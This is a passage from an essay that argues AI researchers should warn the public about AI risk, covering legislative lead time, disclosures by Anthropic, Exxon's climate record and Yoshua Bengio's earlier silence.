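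The two choices also support each other. Amodei says that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon took more interest in it. If a company fears losing researchers over safety, those who stay have more bargaining power.

### What silence costs

Critics of warnings easily leave out the harm of not giving one, because it is harder to see than the harm a warning may have done, such as prompting a new company or a wasted law.

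The most obvious loss from delaying a warning is time. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law and another 18 months to put it into force. A scientist who expects serious danger in four years then has six months to warn the public. If the scientist waits a year to be more certain, the law will take effect six months after the danger is expected.

Governments also lose information that they can't get elsewhere. Outsiders can't examine a model that a company hasn't released, so they depend on what its staff choose to tell them. Anthropic publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Legislators writing rules for the release of AI models would want to know that many of the people building them think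 the latest ones are unsafe to release, and they learned this because employees talked to a reporter.

Warning experts about a danger allows them to examine it. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. If the company had withheld the result, others would have kept adopting the standards without knowing that they might need further review.

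Silence can damage trust as well. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Internal documents that journalists published in 2015 gave campaigners evidence that the company had known more than it admitted. AI researchers who hide their fears also risk losing trust if those fears later become public.

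If cautious scientists stay quiet, the public still hears about AI from people who are selling it and people who are more certain that disaster is coming. The public is then less likely to learn that a serious expert can think catastrophe is unlikely and still worth preventing.

Bengio's own silence before 2023 had a different cause. He writes that he played down his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier. Nobody can know what governments would have done with the extra years, but those early critics had a harder time being heard while the field's most respected researchers disagreed with them.

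A scientist can try to avoid the harms of publicity by warning officials in private. This suits some dangers, such as a software flaw that criminals could exploit before anyone fixes it. For a danger as broad as losing control of AI, a private warning leaves the decision to a few people whom nobody else can question and who may be the most tempted to build the technology first. It also denies the public any say over a risk to their own lives.
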